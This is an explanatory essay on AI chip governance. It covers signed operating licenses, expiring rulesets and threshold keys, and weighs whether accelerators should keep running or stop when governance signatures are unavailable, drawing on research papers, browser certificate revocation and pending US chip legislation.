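# What AI chips should do when their governance keys are unavailable

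## How an AI chip can come to depend on a signing key

AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100, are specialized processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. Only a few firms can make the most advanced ones, and training a frontier model takes many thousands of them, so governments that want some control over AI have often regulated the chips. Existing rules mostly apply when chips are sold, by barring exports or requiring permits for them. Since early 2024, researchers have proposed rules that the hardware itself would enforce after the sale. An accelerator would keep working only as long as it kept receiving digitally signed permissions, or digitally signed updates to its rules, from a regulator, a chipmaker or a group of states.

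Requiring a signed license would give a chip a new way to fail. A working chip whose owner has broken no rule could still be left without a signature because a fire destroyed the signing key, the people who must sign cannot agree, or the office that used to sign has closed. Designers have to decide in advance whether the chip will then keep running, run with reduced capability, or stop. No government yet requires this kind of licensing, so most of the evidence about how signing keys fail comes from other systems that depend on them.

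### Signatures and firmware

A digital signature is a number computed from a message and a private key, which is a long secret number. Anyone with the matching public key, a second number, can check that the holder of the private key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. Nobody can make signatures with the public key, so a chip can carry it openly, and an attacker who takes the chip apart finds no secret to steal. But if the private key is lost, nobody can rebuild it from the public key, however many chips hold a copy.

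AI chips already use signatures to protect their firmware, the low-level code that runs on the device itself. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the two usual safeguards, secure boot and rollback protection. With secure boot, the chip checks at start-up that the manufacturer signed its firmware, and doesn't start if the check fails. Rollback protection keeps a minimum version number in secure memory. That number can only go up, so an owner can't escape a new restriction by reinstalling older signed firmware. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) notes that Nvidia's product brief for the H100 lists both features.

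Today's chips already depend on a signing key, but only weakly, because the signature on their firmware never expires. If Nvidia lost its firmware key tomorrow, every H100 would keep running its current firmware but couldn't get a patch. The proposals add an expiry date, so a chip can stop working if it doesn't get a new signature.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) explains why someone might make a chip depend on a signing key. The chip's owner controls what information reaches it and could block any "stop" signal. A regulator that wants a dependable off-switch therefore has to keep sending the chip permission to run, and withhold that permission to shut it down.

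### Licenses that run out and rules that expire

A governance key is a private signing key whose signatures a chip needs either to run or to change its rules.

An operating license is a signed message that lets a chip do a set amount of work or run for a set time. It is different from an export license, which is legal permission to ship something. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), an early and influential statement of the idea from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed a security module on every high-performance data-center AI chip. The module would block the chip unless the chip had up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a current license. The issuer decides case by case and can renew one company's license while refusing to renew another's.

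A ruleset with an expiry date applies to everyone at once. Petrie and colleagues propose a "guarantee processor", an auxiliary chip that sits with the accelerator inside a tamper-proof enclosure and enforces rules such as a cap on the computation used for one model. Owners would have to install a signed firmware update once every "update lifetime", for example every three months, or the guarantee processor would block the accelerator.

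In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) apply the idea to a treaty. Each new version of the rules would need signatures from all the approvers (the states or blocs whose consent is required), and a clock on the device would track how long that version remains valid. They suggest lifetimes of about a month for the earliest versions, so that bug fixes spread quickly, and longer ones once the firmware is stable. If the approvers can't agree on new rules, a fraction of them, such as a majority, could sign an extension that prolongs the current rules without changing them.

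Once signatures stop, an idle chip doesn't use up a license that counts work, but the time limit on its ruleset keeps running even if the chip is in a warehouse. Issuing licenses is also largely clerical, while a new ruleset requires agreement on its contents, so politics can delay it even when every key is safe.

Petrie and Aarne also describe combining the two by having each license name the lowest firmware version it will work with. If an owner skips an update, the next license doesn't unlock the chip. The rules then need no expiry date of their own, and if there were a deadlock over new rules, the old ones would stay in effect for as long as somebody kept signing licenses.

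### One license, from signature to halt

The most concrete account of a license cycle is Petrie's 2024 design, which needs no new hardware on chips that already have secure boot, rollback protection and some secure memory. It goes like this:

1. The regulator writes a small file that contains a device ID, a license ID and an allowance in clock cycles (10<sup>15</sup> in the paper's example), and signs it with the private key. The file can travel by any route, email included.
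2. When the chip starts up, and again whenever an allowance runs out, it searches its local memory for an unused license.
3. It runs four checks. The device ID must match its own. The license ID must be higher than any it has used before. The allowance must be a sensible number, so not a negative one. And the signature must fit both the message and the regulator's public key.
4. If the license passes, the chip stores the license ID, so that the same file can't work twice, and adds the allowance to a meter.
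5. The meter counts down as the chip works.
6. At zero the chip halts and searches for another license. If it finds none, it sends an error message and does no computation until a valid one arrives.

A chip running at two billion cycles a second, roughly the pace of a current accelerator, takes a little under six days of continuous work to complete 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. Petrie meters cycles because every AI chip can count them and they track running time closely. Other quantities would also work, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists energy use, arithmetic operations and the volume of data that moves to memory among the candidates.

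The grace period is the time between a chip's last valid authorization and the moment the default takes effect. Its length depends on seemingly minor details, such as how many licenses a chip can hold. The 2024 design allows several at once, so an owner with a stock of them might have weeks. Petrie treats such stockpiling as an attack, because it could let an owner keep using a chip during a deliberate halt, and suggests that regulators require proof that a chip has used its old licenses before they issue more. But the same stock would protect an honest owner if the regulator's key were destroyed.

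Memory matters too. The most tamper-resistant place to record used licenses is a bank of one-time fuses, and Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits there. If each license used up one bit, a chip with a hundred bits and a five-year working life would need licenses that each last about eighteen days. For chips with no suitable memory the paper offers a variant: at every start-up the chip generates a fresh random request, and the regulator signs that. Nobody can stockpile answers to requests that don't exist yet. The price is that a reboot in the middle of an outage would stop the chip on the spot. (Even in the main design, switching the power off forfeits whatever remains of the current license.)

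The firmware contains the regulator's public key, and the manufacturer signs the firmware with a key of its own. If the regulator lost its private key, the manufacturer could in principle ship firmware with a new public key, and licensing could resume. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes wiring the public keys into the circuit itself, so a firmware update could not replace them.

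### Sharing the power to sign

A single private key kept in one building is vulnerable to theft and loss. The standard remedy is a threshold scheme, in which any *k* of *n* custodians (the people or bodies that hold a key, or a share of one) can together produce a valid authorization. Petrie mentions two-thirds of the approved regulators as one possible threshold.

If three regulators each hold a signing key, a chip can require signatures from any two of them before it accepts a firmware update. Petrie and Aarne give pseudocode for this check. The chip computes a short fingerprint of the new firmware, then goes through the attached signatures, skipping any signer who isn't on its list or has already been counted. It checks each remaining signature against that signer's public key and accepts the update once it has counted two valid signatures. If one key is destroyed, the other two regulators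 can still sign, and a thief who steals one key can't authorize an update. But if two keys are lost, or two regulators decline to sign, the chip can't be updated. In general, when *k* of *n* signatures are required, the blocking minority is *n* − *k* + 1 signers, which is two in this case.

Raising *k* makes theft harder but loss more dangerous. Aarne and Petrie's basic treaty design is the extreme case because it requires every approver to sign a new ruleset, so one lost key or one veto is enough to block it. This is why they add a lifetime extension as an easier route.

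### How far along the technology is

Nobody has built most of this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty mechanisms on a four-step scale. It places hardware off-switches, remote disablement and hardware-enforced licensing at "requires R&D", meaning that they are plausible but lack working prototypes, and multiparty cryptographic control of training runs one step lower, at "speculative". In 2024, Petrie estimated that a firmware-only proof of concept might take three months, and CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop properly hardened hardware. The closest commercial product is Intel On Demand, which, as O'Gara and colleagues note, sells customers licenses that unlock functions on chips they already have. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements,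 of which six include kill-switches (four), firmware-based licensing (three) or both. The Chip Security Act, which the US Congress was considering in November 2026 as a possible part of the annual defense bill, is more modest and focuses on where chips are. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the act would have exporters track chips through inspections, company attestations or location signals. The committee text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) likewise calls for a way to verify whether someone has diverted a chip, which is much less than requiring a license for the chip to run.

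### When the signature does not come

The most extreme failure is the loss of every copy of the keys. Petrie (2025) concludes that an attacker who destroyed all copies of the authorization keys would permanently disable the chips. Petrie's countermeasures are encrypted backups in several places, strict physical access controls, and hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that store a key and sign with it without revealing it. An accident could have the same effect. For example, enough custodians might lose their shares of a key one by one over years without anyone keeping count.

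When custodians disagree, they still have working keys, but too few of them sign. Aarne and Petrie warn that if negotiations over the next update fail, every device under the agreement could lock down, and that an approver could exploit this to extract concessions from the others. Recovery is quick once the parties settle, since signing takes only a moment, but they have no deadline for settling. Ansari lists how to handle an unresponsive signatory among the major open questions for multiparty control.

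The signing body may also cease to exist, for example if a legislature abolishes the agency, a treaty lapses or a chipmaker goes bankrupt. The key may still be intact while nobody has the authority to use it or several claimants say they do. Petrie's 2025 table lists key deletion, key theft and network disruption as external threats, but omits the loss of the authorizer. This is a gap because the hardware might outlive the institution that governs it.

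Someone who steals the signing key can issue licenses that chips accept. Making the chips reject the stolen key stops this, but it also leaves honest owners without valid licenses until the chips accept a replacement.

A broken communication channel is milder and usually temporary. The signer is willing and able to sign, but the message can't get through. Petrie recommends licenses that stay valid for days, with satellite links or physically transported storage devices as a fallback. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains that a chip doesn't need a permanent internet connection, because it can verify a license entirely offline and the owner can renew the license whenever a connection or a courier is available.

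The chip can't distinguish between these cases because its license logic checks only whether a valid unused license is present. It responds the same way to a smuggler whose application the regulator rejected and a law-abiding company whose regulator's vault has flooded. The obvious extra messages wouldn't solve this. The owner could discard a signed notice of refusal before it reached the chip. A signed notice of an outage would need a working key, which the regulator may not have during the outage. The notice would then have to be signed with another key, and the chip would depend on that key as well.

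So the designer has to pick one response to a missing authorization, whatever its cause. A chip is fail-open if it keeps running when no valid authorization arrives, and fail-closed if it stops. Petrie's 2024 design is fail-closed. Degraded operation is a middle option, which can mean a slower chip or a narrower set of permitted tasks. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) allows for either a shutdown or a severe slowdown once a chip has used up its licensed budget, and Ansari describes a RAND scheme in which an unlicensed chip drops to 1 percent of its performance. Petrie and colleagues suggest a baseline ruleset, a restrictive set of permitted computations that no authority can revoke. Any of these is a dead-man default, an outcome that takes effect automatically when an expected signal doesn't arrive. Designers have to choose the default before the signing key becomes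 unavailable, because changing a chip's rules afterwards requires a signature.

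## The case for stopping when no valid signature arrives

The main argument for a fail-closed chip is that nobody can reliably send a chip a command to stop. Suppose a regulator learns that a smuggler has 5,000 accelerators and sends out a signed order to shut them down. The order has to reach the chips through the smuggler's own network. The smuggler can filter it out, unplug the cable or keep the machines in a shielded room, and the chips will keep running. In the 2025 paper on embedded off-switches, Petrie argues for a dead-man design because there is no dependable way to get an "off" signal to hardware that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place. Petrie and colleagues call an expiring license the only reliable kind of remote off-switch.

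If a chip's permission to run expires without a new signature, an owner who blocks the regulator's messages only causes their own chips to stop. The regulator can stop the chips by no longer signing, without having to find them or get a message through to them.

A license scheme that fails open has no off-switch. If chips run when no license arrives, an owner whose application is rejected can carry on without one. Adding a delay doesn't fix this, because if chips unlocked themselves after ninety days without a license, a smuggler would wait ninety days. Licenses might still be useful as paperwork for inspectors to check, but enforcement would then depend on inspections and the threat of fines.

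The same reasoning applies to rulesets. An expiry date limits how long a state can keep running old rules after its rivals have installed stricter ones. Aarne and Petrie consider letting owners simply report which version of the rules their chips run, with retaliation against anyone who falls behind. Under that arrangement, a state could quietly delay a stricter update until its rivals had installed it, and would then be the only one able to break the new rules.

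Permissions would not need to expire in one case, where chips left the factory under very tight rules and updates could only loosen them. Owners only block messages they don't want, and they would want every one of these updates. Aarne and Petrie call this design a ratchet. Its drawback is that nobody could make owners fix a security hole, or add a restriction when evidence of a new danger appeared. A regulator who might need to tighten the rules later still needs permissions that expire.

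### How web browsers dealt with blocked signals

No one has tested any of this on AI chips, but web browsers have had a similar problem for years. A secure website presents a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to that site. If a thief steals the site's private key, the issuer can revoke the certificate. Browsers used to check for revocation by querying the issuer's server, and if no answer came, they connected anyway. Engineers call this soft-fail, the browser's version of fail-open.

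Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, described the flaw in soft-fail in *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a post on the blog ImperialViolet. An attacker who can intercept a connection can usually block the revocation check as well. Langley compared soft-fail to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash", because it works except when someone needs it. But browser makers had good reason to choose it, since a browser that required an answer would have cut people off from legitimate websites. Public Wi-Fi networks with login pages often block all other traffic, including traffic to the issuer's servers, and those servers sometimes go down. *F-PKI* (2021), a proposal for reforming web certificates, adds that requiring an answer is practical only if the servers a browser depends on are redundant and almost always available.

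Chrome instead pushed a list of revoked certificates to users through its update system. Langley argued on ImperialViolet that an attacker would then have to block updates continuously from the moment of revocation, which is much harder than blocking one check. That works for browsers because the user is the potential victim and wants the update. But the owner of a governed chip is the person the regulator wants to restrain, and because the owner always controls its connection to the outside world, they could easily block updates for years. The case for expiring permission therefore looks stronger for chips than for the web.

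Even the web has been moving towards certificates that expire sooner. *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* (McPherrin, 2026) announced that Let's Encrypt, a major certificate issuer, now offers certificates that last 160 hours. It did this because revocation is unreliable, so a thief could go on using a stolen key for up to 90 days. Let's Encrypt also plans to cut its default lifetime from 90 days to 45. But the six-day certificates are optional, because many website operators haven't automated their renewals. The comparison with chips is also limited, because a website whose issuer fails can get a certificate from another, while a chip accepts licenses only from signers whose public keys it already has.

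### What a working off-switch would be good for

Petrie accepts that direct physical control of data centers is the most straightforward way to govern chips. The off-switch is for chips that end up where oversight is weak, and for sudden changes in what people know about the risks. For example, a frontier lab might discover that a typical way of developing AI produces power-seeking systems capable of making bioweapons. Regulators might then want to halt a great many chips within days. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes licenses that could renew automatically in normal times and that authorities could refuse to renew in an emergency, even for chips with no network connection.

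Chips that fail closed could also help governments verify treaties. Aarne and Petrie describe a "missing chips problem", in which a government claims to have lost a shipment of chips but runs them in a secret data center, where other governments can't inspect them. If the chips fail closed, and the government can show that it has issued no licenses for them, the others know that the chips are idle wherever they are. Petrie and colleagues point out, though, that proving a government never issued a license is harder than proving that it did. If the chips failed open, proving this wouldn't help, because a missing chip could run without a license. O'Gara and colleagues expect enforceable licensing to give countries more confidence in one another's compliance, and this is one way it could do so.

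### The 2025 embedded off-switch

The most thorough fail-closed design, from Petrie's 2025 paper, places thousands of small "security blocks" across each chip. Every block does a minor but necessary job, such as adding numbers or routing data, and stops when its permission runs out. An attacker would have to get past a large number of separate circuits without damaging the logic around them, whereas in computer security one gap is usually enough. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about half a percent of a chip like the H100.

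To get a license, a block generates a random 128-bit number, known as a nonce, and the chip passes it to the authorizer, probably through the owner. The authorizer signs a license that is valid only for that number. The block checks the signature and, if it is genuine, adds a set amount to its usage allowance. Four rules govern the allowance:

- It is zero when the chip powers on.
- It rises by a set amount with each valid license.
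- It falls by one with each operation.
- When it reaches zero, the block halts the logic it controls.

Petrie wants the public keys wired into the circuit because someone who wrote them onto finished chips could install the wrong ones, by accident or on purpose.

These choices make the off-switch hard to evade. Old licenses are useless because their numbers won't recur. A thief has to cut the power to carry a chip away, so a stolen chip arrives with an allowance of zero and needs a new license before it will work. An owner who expects a halt can't stockpile licenses beforehand.

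### What the same choices do in an outage

An honest owner whose authorizer has lost its key is in much the same position as the thief. The chips keep running on whatever allowance they have left. If a server crashes or the building briefly loses power, the affected chips restart with no allowance and wait for a signature that nobody can make. Petrie also suggests that blocks could reset their allowance when they detect signs of tampering, in which case a false alarm would have the same effect. A data center would therefore lose machines as they restarted, well before their allowances were due to run out. Its operators would presumably stop doing maintenance that required a reboot.

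Chip operators couldn't prepare by storing licenses, but they could ask for top-ups early. Petrie sets no limit on the allowance, so a cooperative authorizer could let each chip build up a reserve, though it would last only until the chip restarted.

A permanently lost key would be even worse. A firmware update can't replace a key built into the circuit, although it could replace the key in the 2024 design. The authorizer could only put a new key into new chips, so the old ones would stay off. Petrie notes that hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture, and longer to replace what is already in use. If the key were stolen, no one could make existing chips reject it, and the thief's licenses would work for as long as the chips did.

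Being able to replace keys also creates risks. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, warns that anyone who stole the manufacturer's signing key, or bribed the right employee, could make doctored firmware look legitimate. Fixing the keys permanently in the circuit prevents that attack but also removes the means of recovery.

The embedded design also needs a great many signatures. In a footnote about the odds of a repeated nonce, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licenses per block per day, which comes to two billion licenses a day, or about 23,000 a second. If each license needs its own signature, no committee of officials could approve them by hand. The keys would have to sit in automated systems that run around the clock, and those systems would need the kind of reliability that *F-PKI* requires of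 servers browsers depend on. A short failure of the signing service would matter far more with this design than in a scheme where an official signs a few files each month.

One of the other block types Petrie sketches replaces the random number with a block ID and a counter that goes up with each license. Since the counter's next value is predictable, an authorizer could help owners by signing licenses ahead of time and leaving them with somebody trustworthy. Petrie doesn't propose this, and it would only help if every block on the chip worked that way. The paper instead recommends mixing several types on each chip, so that no single weakness defeats them all. Some would rely on secret data that the authorizer shares with each block and would have to keep safe for years. Mixing types also creates more ways for a chip to be shut down by accident. A chip with part of its logic halted gives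 faulty results, so losing the keys or secrets for just one type could be enough to disable it.

### Stored licenses help honest owners and weaken a halt

By contrast, the 2024 firmware design lets an owner keep several licenses in reserve. The example license lasts a little under six days of continuous use, so ten could keep a chip running for about two months after the regulator's last message.

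The two-month reserve gives the regulator time to set up a new key if a fire destroys the old one. It also lets chips keep computing for two months after the regulator orders a halt because of a dangerous discovery, which could be long enough to finish whatever the halt was meant to prevent. Each day added to the reserve allows more time to replace a lost key but also delays a halt by a day.

The regulator can't solve this by recalling the licenses, because the owner can block the recall message too. It can only limit how many are outstanding, which is why Petrie suggests that chips prove they have used their old licenses before they get more. The regulator could then allow each chip one spare license, for example, and accept that a halt may take up to twelve days to take effect. How long the delay should be depends on how harmful a shutdown would be compared with a period of unenforced rules.

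A less strict version of fail-closed can also preserve an off-switch. The blocked-signal argument requires that permission eventually run out, not that a reboot end it. The zero allowance at power-on seems to come largely from a shortage of suitable memory. Petrie explains that keeping an unused allowance through a power cut would take rewritable memory that the owner can't tamper with. A chip with such memory could keep running after a restart while the keys are unavailable and still stop on schedule.

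### Backups, couriers and their limits

Petrie recommends backups, hardware security modules and access controls, which should make the total loss of a key much less likely, although each backup must be guarded too. Petrie also suggests giving different batches of chips different keys to limit the damage from a theft. That would help with accidents as well, because losing one key would disable only one batch.

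Petrie recommends licenses that last for days in case the network breaks, which seems inconsistent with the two licenses a day in the footnote. How long a license lasts matters if a courier has to carry the messages. In the 2024 design, the regulator can send a license without hearing from the chip first. In the embedded design, someone has to take the chips' random numbers to the authorizer and bring the licenses back. The data would be easy to carry, since at Petrie's estimate of about 10 kilobytes per chip, the requests from 100,000 chips would fit in a gigabyte. But the round trip has to finish before the allowance runs out, and half a day might not be enough. If the chips have restarted in the meantime, they do nothing until the courier returns.

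None of these measures does much about a deadlock. Even if every backup is intact and every satellite link works, too few custodians may be willing to sign. A week-long license then gives them a week to agree before the chips stop. Requiring several parties to cooperate protects against theft but also makes deadlock possible. Petrie doesn't try to solve this, and says in a footnote that how authorizers reach their decisions is outside the paper's scope. Because a deadlock could still stop the chips, good key management answers only part of the case against fail-closed chips.

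Backups of the key don't help if the signing body is dissolved. If the law names a successor, the handover could take an afternoon. If it doesn't, the people guarding the key must either sign without authority or let the chips stop. Each extra backup makes this slightly worse by giving someone else the chance to sign without permission. The statute or treaty that creates the signing body has to settle who succeeds it before any chip depends on its signatures.

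Defenders of fail-closed chips can at least argue that a deadlock is reversible. Losing every copy of a hardwired key is permanent, but backups guard against that, so fail-closed chips are easier to defend if the backups are very good.

### Should one party be able to stop everything?

Aarne and Petrie consider the view that a deadlock is desirable. If advanced AI could affect everyone, and might even threaten humanity's survival, then perhaps it should be developed only while all the major stakeholders consent. On this view, a chip that stops when one of them withholds a signature is working as it should.

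The default affects which approver a veto favors. Aarne and Petrie observe that when every approver must agree to a new restriction, the approver most willing to take risks sets the level of risk for everyone, because it can block any tightening. This holds if the old rules stay in force until everyone agrees. If the chips stop instead, the most cautious approver has the advantage, because development needs its signature to continue. Someone who thinks reckless development is the greater danger will prefer that the chips stop, while someone more worried about obstruction will prefer that the old rules continue.

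One objection to stopping is that a state might withhold its signature for reasons unrelated to safety, such as extracting concessions from the others. Stopping could also harm hospitals, banks and others who rely on AI already in service and have no part in the dispute. Aarne and Petrie think the veto would be more feasible if it covered only chips for research and development. Chips that run existing systems could follow a baseline ruleset that lets them continue this work but prevents their use in developing new models. That would remove much of the harm to bystanders. But Aarne and Petrie also say that a baseline ruleset would be very hard to build into early versions of the technology, so the most attractive form of the veto may not be available at first. They also doubt that major states would accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely. Ansari expects many states to object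 to remote disablement altogether if it concentrates so much leverage in one place.

Aarne and Petrie describe an alternative in which fail-closed chips don't give any one state a veto, because a license from any of several major states is enough to keep them running. The chips stop only if all of those states refuse to sign, so no single state could shut down another's data centers, and the loss of one state's key would do little harm. The off-switch is weaker, though, because an owner could keep running chips with one government's help even if every other government wanted to stop them.

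## The case for continuing to run

A company that owns 10,000 accelerators and follows every rule could still lose the use of all of them if its regulator lost a key. It can buy spare power supplies and a second network line, but nothing that would protect it from losing access this way. Owners therefore have good reason to want fail-open chips, as do chipmakers and the countries that import the chips.

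Failing open is much easier to defend for rulesets than for licenses, which restrain nobody once they fail open. A chip can keep enforcing the last ruleset it accepted, so a cap on the size of training runs would still bind the owner years after the signing body had dissolved. At worst, the rules would become outdated.

### Chipmakers and importing countries

In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a blog post from August 2025, Nvidia argues that a built-in way to disable processors would help hackers and hostile actors, and that owners can't remove a flaw in the circuit itself. It favors layered security, so that no single weakness can shut a system down. It compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake, and says its processors are used in equipment such as CT scanners and air-traffic radar.

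Part of this argument doesn't apply to the licensing proposals. Much of the post argues against secret backdoors, whereas a licensing law would be public. The list of equipment also includes game consoles and casino machines, while Aarne and Petrie would put enforcement only on specialized AI chips. But a governance key is still a single point of failure, however many layers of security the rest of the system has.

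Nvidia also cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. An escrow system would have given the government access to the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in the design, and Nvidia argues that the very existence of a government backdoor reduced trust in the technology. The comparison is imperfect, because stolen Clipper keys would have exposed private messages, whereas a stolen governance key would let the thief issue licenses but not read anyone's data. In both cases, though, every user depends on someone else to keep a key secure.

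Importing countries worry that a foreign government will switch their chips off on purpose. On July 31, 2025, shortly before Nvidia's post, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip sold in China. The regulator demanded an explanation of the chip's "backdoor safety risks", according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025). Its reasons, quoted by TRT World, were that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature. Nvidia replied the same day that its chips have no backdoors and give nobody remote access or control. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* adds that Chinese law doesn't usually treat a summons as a penalty.

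A foreign regulator questioned Nvidia about chips that, by Nvidia's account, had no such feature, and cited a proposal in Washington among its reasons. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* makes the related argument that a government tracking mandate would create an impression of growing US control over American AI technology, even though companies have sound commercial reasons to check where their chips are.

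An importing country would find it hard to verify a promise that its chips will fail open. Aarne and Petrie note speculation that the National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They warn that if one bloc built the processors that govern another bloc's chips, it could hide flaws in the license mechanism and use them to restrict those chips. One of their remedies is to pass everything through one processor from each bloc and lock the device if the outputs disagree. That would make a hidden flaw harder to exploit, but it would also add another way for a chip to stop. A suspicious importer might reasonably prefer a chip with no license mechanism.

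### What Congress is considering

In 2025 Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, told Reuters he would propose rules to track exported chips and keep them from booting if they weren't properly licensed under export controls. He later cosponsored the Chip Security Act, which includes the tracking but not the boot restriction.

The act would not require a chip to stop. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, a paper in support of the bill, quotes a clause saying that the bill may not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The clause predates the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, but the passages Rehman quotes from the March text are still about detecting diverted chips. The Commerce Department would have a year from enactment to require a detection mechanism,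 which must use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the act becomes law. Commerce would struggle to justify a hardware off-switch under that wording, because Ansari rates the technology as still needing research and development.

Commerce would choose among the methods the bill allows. The Center for AI Safety points out that on-site audits would suit data centers that stay offline. The toughest option is a "ping", in which a chip signals its location when it comes online. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a popular method in which a "landmark server" at a known location sends the chip a signal and the chip replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. The round-trip time puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server.

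Aarne and Petrie describe a region lock, in which a device shuts down if it can't show that it is close enough to an authorized landmark server. If such a server failed, law-abiding owners nearby could lose the use of their chips. Under the Chip Security Act, a chip that didn't respond would keep running, and somebody would have to find out why it hadn't responded. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which criticizes the bill, explains that exporters would have to notify the Commerce Department if they had credible information that a chip was in an unauthorized place or that someone had tampered with its security mechanism.

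Stronger measures could come later. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy reports that the bill would also have the Commerce Department assess whether chips need further mechanisms, which might check a chip's workload, slow the chip down or switch it off. The think tank CSIS likewise found in *The Architecture of AI Leadership* that the draft put off throttling until after a feasibility study. A law that rules out requiring a kill switch but commissions a study of one might do little to reassure an importing country that fears remote denial.

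The industry's objections to tracking have weakened. MIT Technology Review reported on November 12, 2026 that Nvidia representatives had privately told Foster they could implement the bill's measures, according to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Foster recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, had called the same mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

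Three weeks later, Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate Banking Committee that the company had deployed a tool called Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling (Huang, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). Customers use the tool to monitor their own chips, which is consistent with Nvidia's 2025 post approving of optional software under the user's control.

On the day of that testimony, the committee's chair, Tim Scott, backed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defense bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, writes that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include three bills and needed only Scott's approval. As of December 4, Congress had not passed the package. The main bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of chips comparable to Nvidia's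 Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. China had objected in July that the measures threatened global supply chains, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. A sales ban doesn't control how a chip works after someone has bought it, so lawmakers can pass one without deciding what the chip should do without a signature.

### Reporting without a lock

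States could base a treaty on the same principle. In what Aarne and Petrie call a verification-based agreement, the guarantee processor beside each accelerator produces evidence of what the chip has done, and the owner shows it to the other parties. Nothing on the chip enforces the rules. The owner always knows what they are disclosing and may refuse, and the other states then decide how to interpret the refusal. If they conclude that someone is cheating, they can retaliate or abandon the agreement.

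These chips work without an outside signature. If the treaty's secretariat closed, they would keep running and governments could exchange reports directly. Governments would also gain no new power to restrict anyone's computing, which addresses much of what importing countries fear. However, compliance depends entirely on whether states think cheating is worth it.

Aarne and Petrie built a simple model of that decision. Two major states or blocs have an agreement, and each can cooperate by keeping to it or defect by secretly breaking it. Once one side detects a defection, it defects too, and an unrestricted race begins. The model has four quantities:

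- U(C) is the value to each state of continued cooperation, which the model sets at 1.
- U(W) is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe, as a multiple of U(C).
- P(doom) is the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war or a loss of control over AI systems.
- P(W | D) is the probability that a state wins the race, given that it defected first.

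Losing the race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe. A state that defects first can therefore expect U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D), while a state that cooperates gets 1. Neither side gains by defecting as long as

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1.

For their main example, Aarne and Petrie set U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 10 percent. They base P(doom) loosely on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They use a higher figure because an uncoordinated race would presumably be more dangerous and because smaller catastrophes count too. With these numbers, a state would need a 74 percent chance of winning for defection to be worthwhile. The table gives the threshold for other values.

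| Value of winning, U(W) | Chance of catastrophe, P(doom) | Defection pays if the chance of winning is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 5 | 10% | 22% |

The bottom row shows how much depends on U(W). Aarne and Petrie estimate that a state that valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size would have a U(W) between 2 and 10. They think 1.5 is a reasonable compromise between that range and the value for a state that mostly wants to keep what it has. But if the true figure is 5, a state does better by cheating even when the other side notices at once and each side is equally likely to win the race. With a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, perfect detection keeps the agreement stable only if U(W) is below about 2.2.

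The paper also gives a shortcut, under which cooperation is stable if P(doom) is greater than 1 / U(W), however likely the defector is to win. This doesn't follow from the paper's own inequality. Setting P(W | D) to 1 in the inequality gives a threshold of 1 − 1 / U(W), which matches the shortcut only when U(W) is 2. Suppose U(W) is 4 and P(doom) is 30 percent. The agreement is stable under the shortcut, but under the inequality any state with more than about a 36 percent chance of winning does better by defecting. The main example doesn't use the shortcut, so the error doesn't affect its 74 percent figure.

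Another weakness, which Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, is that the model assigns defeat by a rival no more value than extinction. Most governments would presumably prefer defeat by other humans to extinction. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the threshold in the main example would drop from 74 to about 68 percent, so the agreement would be somewhat more fragile.

A state that is already ahead may not want to join. If its U(W) is 1.5 and it has an 80 percent chance of winning, it would stay out unless it put the chance of catastrophe above about 17 percent. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the state that is behind could offer concessions to make joining more attractive.

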